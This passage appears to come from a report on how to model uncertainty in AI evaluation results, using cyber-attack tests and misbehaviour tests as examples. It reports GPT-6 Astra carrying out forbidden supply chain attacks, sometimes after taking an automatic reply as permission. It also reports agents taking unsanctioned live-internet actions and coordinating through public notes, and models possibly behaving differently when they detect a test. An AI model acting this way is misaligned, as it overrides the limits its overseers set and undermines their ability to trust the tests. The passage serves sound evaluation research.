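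The split also affects how precise the average is. The 350 results in that example would give a standard error of 2.7 percentage points if luck were the only source of variation. If the model instead solves some tasks every time and the others never, the standard error is 6 points, because extra attempts at one task add no information about other tasks of the same kind. AISI allows for this when it estimates how long a cyber task models can complete, by resampling both the tasks and the runs a thousand times and checking how much the estimate changes. Its estimates for the longest tasks still depend on only six exercises.

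AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) describes software that makes the same distinction while a test is running. A statistical model estimates performance on each task and across the group, and the software stops repeating tasks once the estimates are precise enough or have stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, this cut the number of planned attempts by between 57% and 97%. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, gives 200 tasks with ten attempts each as a representative case. The software requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a rare success may be what the tester most needs to know about. If the true rate is 1%, there is about a 90% chance that ten attempts will all fail, but criminals who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about ten times.

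Grouping the tasks by difficulty doesn't always remove the problem. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for a set of hacking challenges on real software and hardware, divided into four difficulty levels. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones, 17% of the hard ones and none at the top level, so its success rate was almost the same across the first three levels. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30%, 39% and 0%. Irregular also reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges "at least once". That figure helps in judging what a patient attacker might do, but it can't be used as the success rate of a single attempt.

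After splitting the variance, a modeller still has to decide where the differences between tasks belong in her program. The program should pick a new task for each attack if attackers face a new kind of problem every time, but only one task per run if they all need an exploit for the same piece of software.

### Tendencies that copies have in common

Some Monte Carlo models of losing control need the probability that an AI system will do something harmful that nobody asked for. Every copy of the system uses the same weights, the numbers set during training, so if training has left it with a tendency to ignore limits, all the copies have that tendency. The copies still differ in their prompts, their circumstances and the random choice of words. A program should therefore draw the strength of the tendency once per run for each AI system and redraw the rest inside the loop.

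AISI measured one such tendency in a simulation where models had to carry out a security test and software outside the test was off limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra still completed a supply chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The rates differ greatly between models from one developer, so drawing a single tendency for all AI systems would be as wrong as drawing a new one for each copy.

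The rate also depends on the situation. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still completed such attacks occasionally. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The rate might have been quite different if a person had answered "no".

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model that misbehaves in 29.2% of tests. If the cause is the model's random choice of words, about 292 copies will misbehave, give or take 14. If the cause is instead a detail that appears in 29.2% of the test prompts, and the company gives every copy the same prompt, all or none of them will misbehave. Testers can distinguish these explanations by repeating each prompt several times and checking whether the results vary.

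A clean test record is hard to interpret. Suppose a model behaves well in 50 tests and its developer then runs 10,000 copies in similar conditions. An analyst who started with a uniform distribution for the rate of misbehaviour should put the probability that at least one copy misbehaves at 99.5%. An analyst who started by giving a 50% chance to a rate of exactly zero should put it at 1.9%. Both have used the evidence correctly, but 50 tests are far too few to settle a question about 10,000 copies, and the conditions may not be similar. OpenAI acknowledges in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not having observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

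A hundred runs of a model with the same weights are a hundred observations of the rate the tester wants to measure, provided the runs can't affect each other. They lose this value if the copies communicate. If ten copies each have a 10% chance of starting an attack and work separately, the chance that all ten attack is one in ten billion. If nine of them read notes left by the tenth and follow its example, the chance is 10%. An analyst who treated those ten attacks as independent would estimate the rate at 92%.

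In July 2026, AISI gave seven models internet access and ran them on two networks, for 122 runs in all. Its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, counts 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people. CyberScoop reports that several agents sometimes collaborated, with one leaving public notes for another. If each instance came from a different run, it happened in 16% of runs, but that figure is an average across seven models, and some of the instances may not be independent. A simulation of many agents needs both the tendency they share and a separate rule for how one agent's actions influence the others, like the stolen password that opens two barriers at once.

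### Doubts that further attempts don't reduce

In all 23 completed Astra runs on Zero Energy, a wrongly configured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers, so they started further inside the network than AISI had intended. The 23 successes are strong evidence about attacks from that starting position but much weaker evidence about attacks from the intended one. Another hundred runs with the same router would not strengthen the evidence about the intended starting position.

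The gap between a simulation and a real company is also the same in every run. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and the models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its computers but no security team. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the Zero Energy results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

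A modeller can represent this gap by drawing, once per run, a factor that reduces the simulated success rate. If real defences might cut the rate by half or by nine tenths, that uncertainty matters much more than whether the simulated rate is 79% or 99%. Tests of misbehaviour have a similar problem, because a model may act differently if it detects signs of a simulation. AISI calls this the main limitation of its supply chain results.

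Estimates also go out of date quickly. On AISI's cyber tests, the best open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Attackers would therefore probably change models at least once in a simulated year. For each model, the program could draw a success rate and the date criminals get access to it, then keep both values for the rest of the run.

There are no repeated trials of alignment difficulty, because nobody can compare many separate histories of AI development. Its distribution therefore has to come mostly from judgement. The results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are three measurements of how models behaved after one company had trained them, presumably with overlapping methods and data. They are some evidence about how well current techniques work on current models, but treating them as three independent draws of alignment difficulty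 would overstate what they show about later systems, since a flaw in the shared methods could affect every model.
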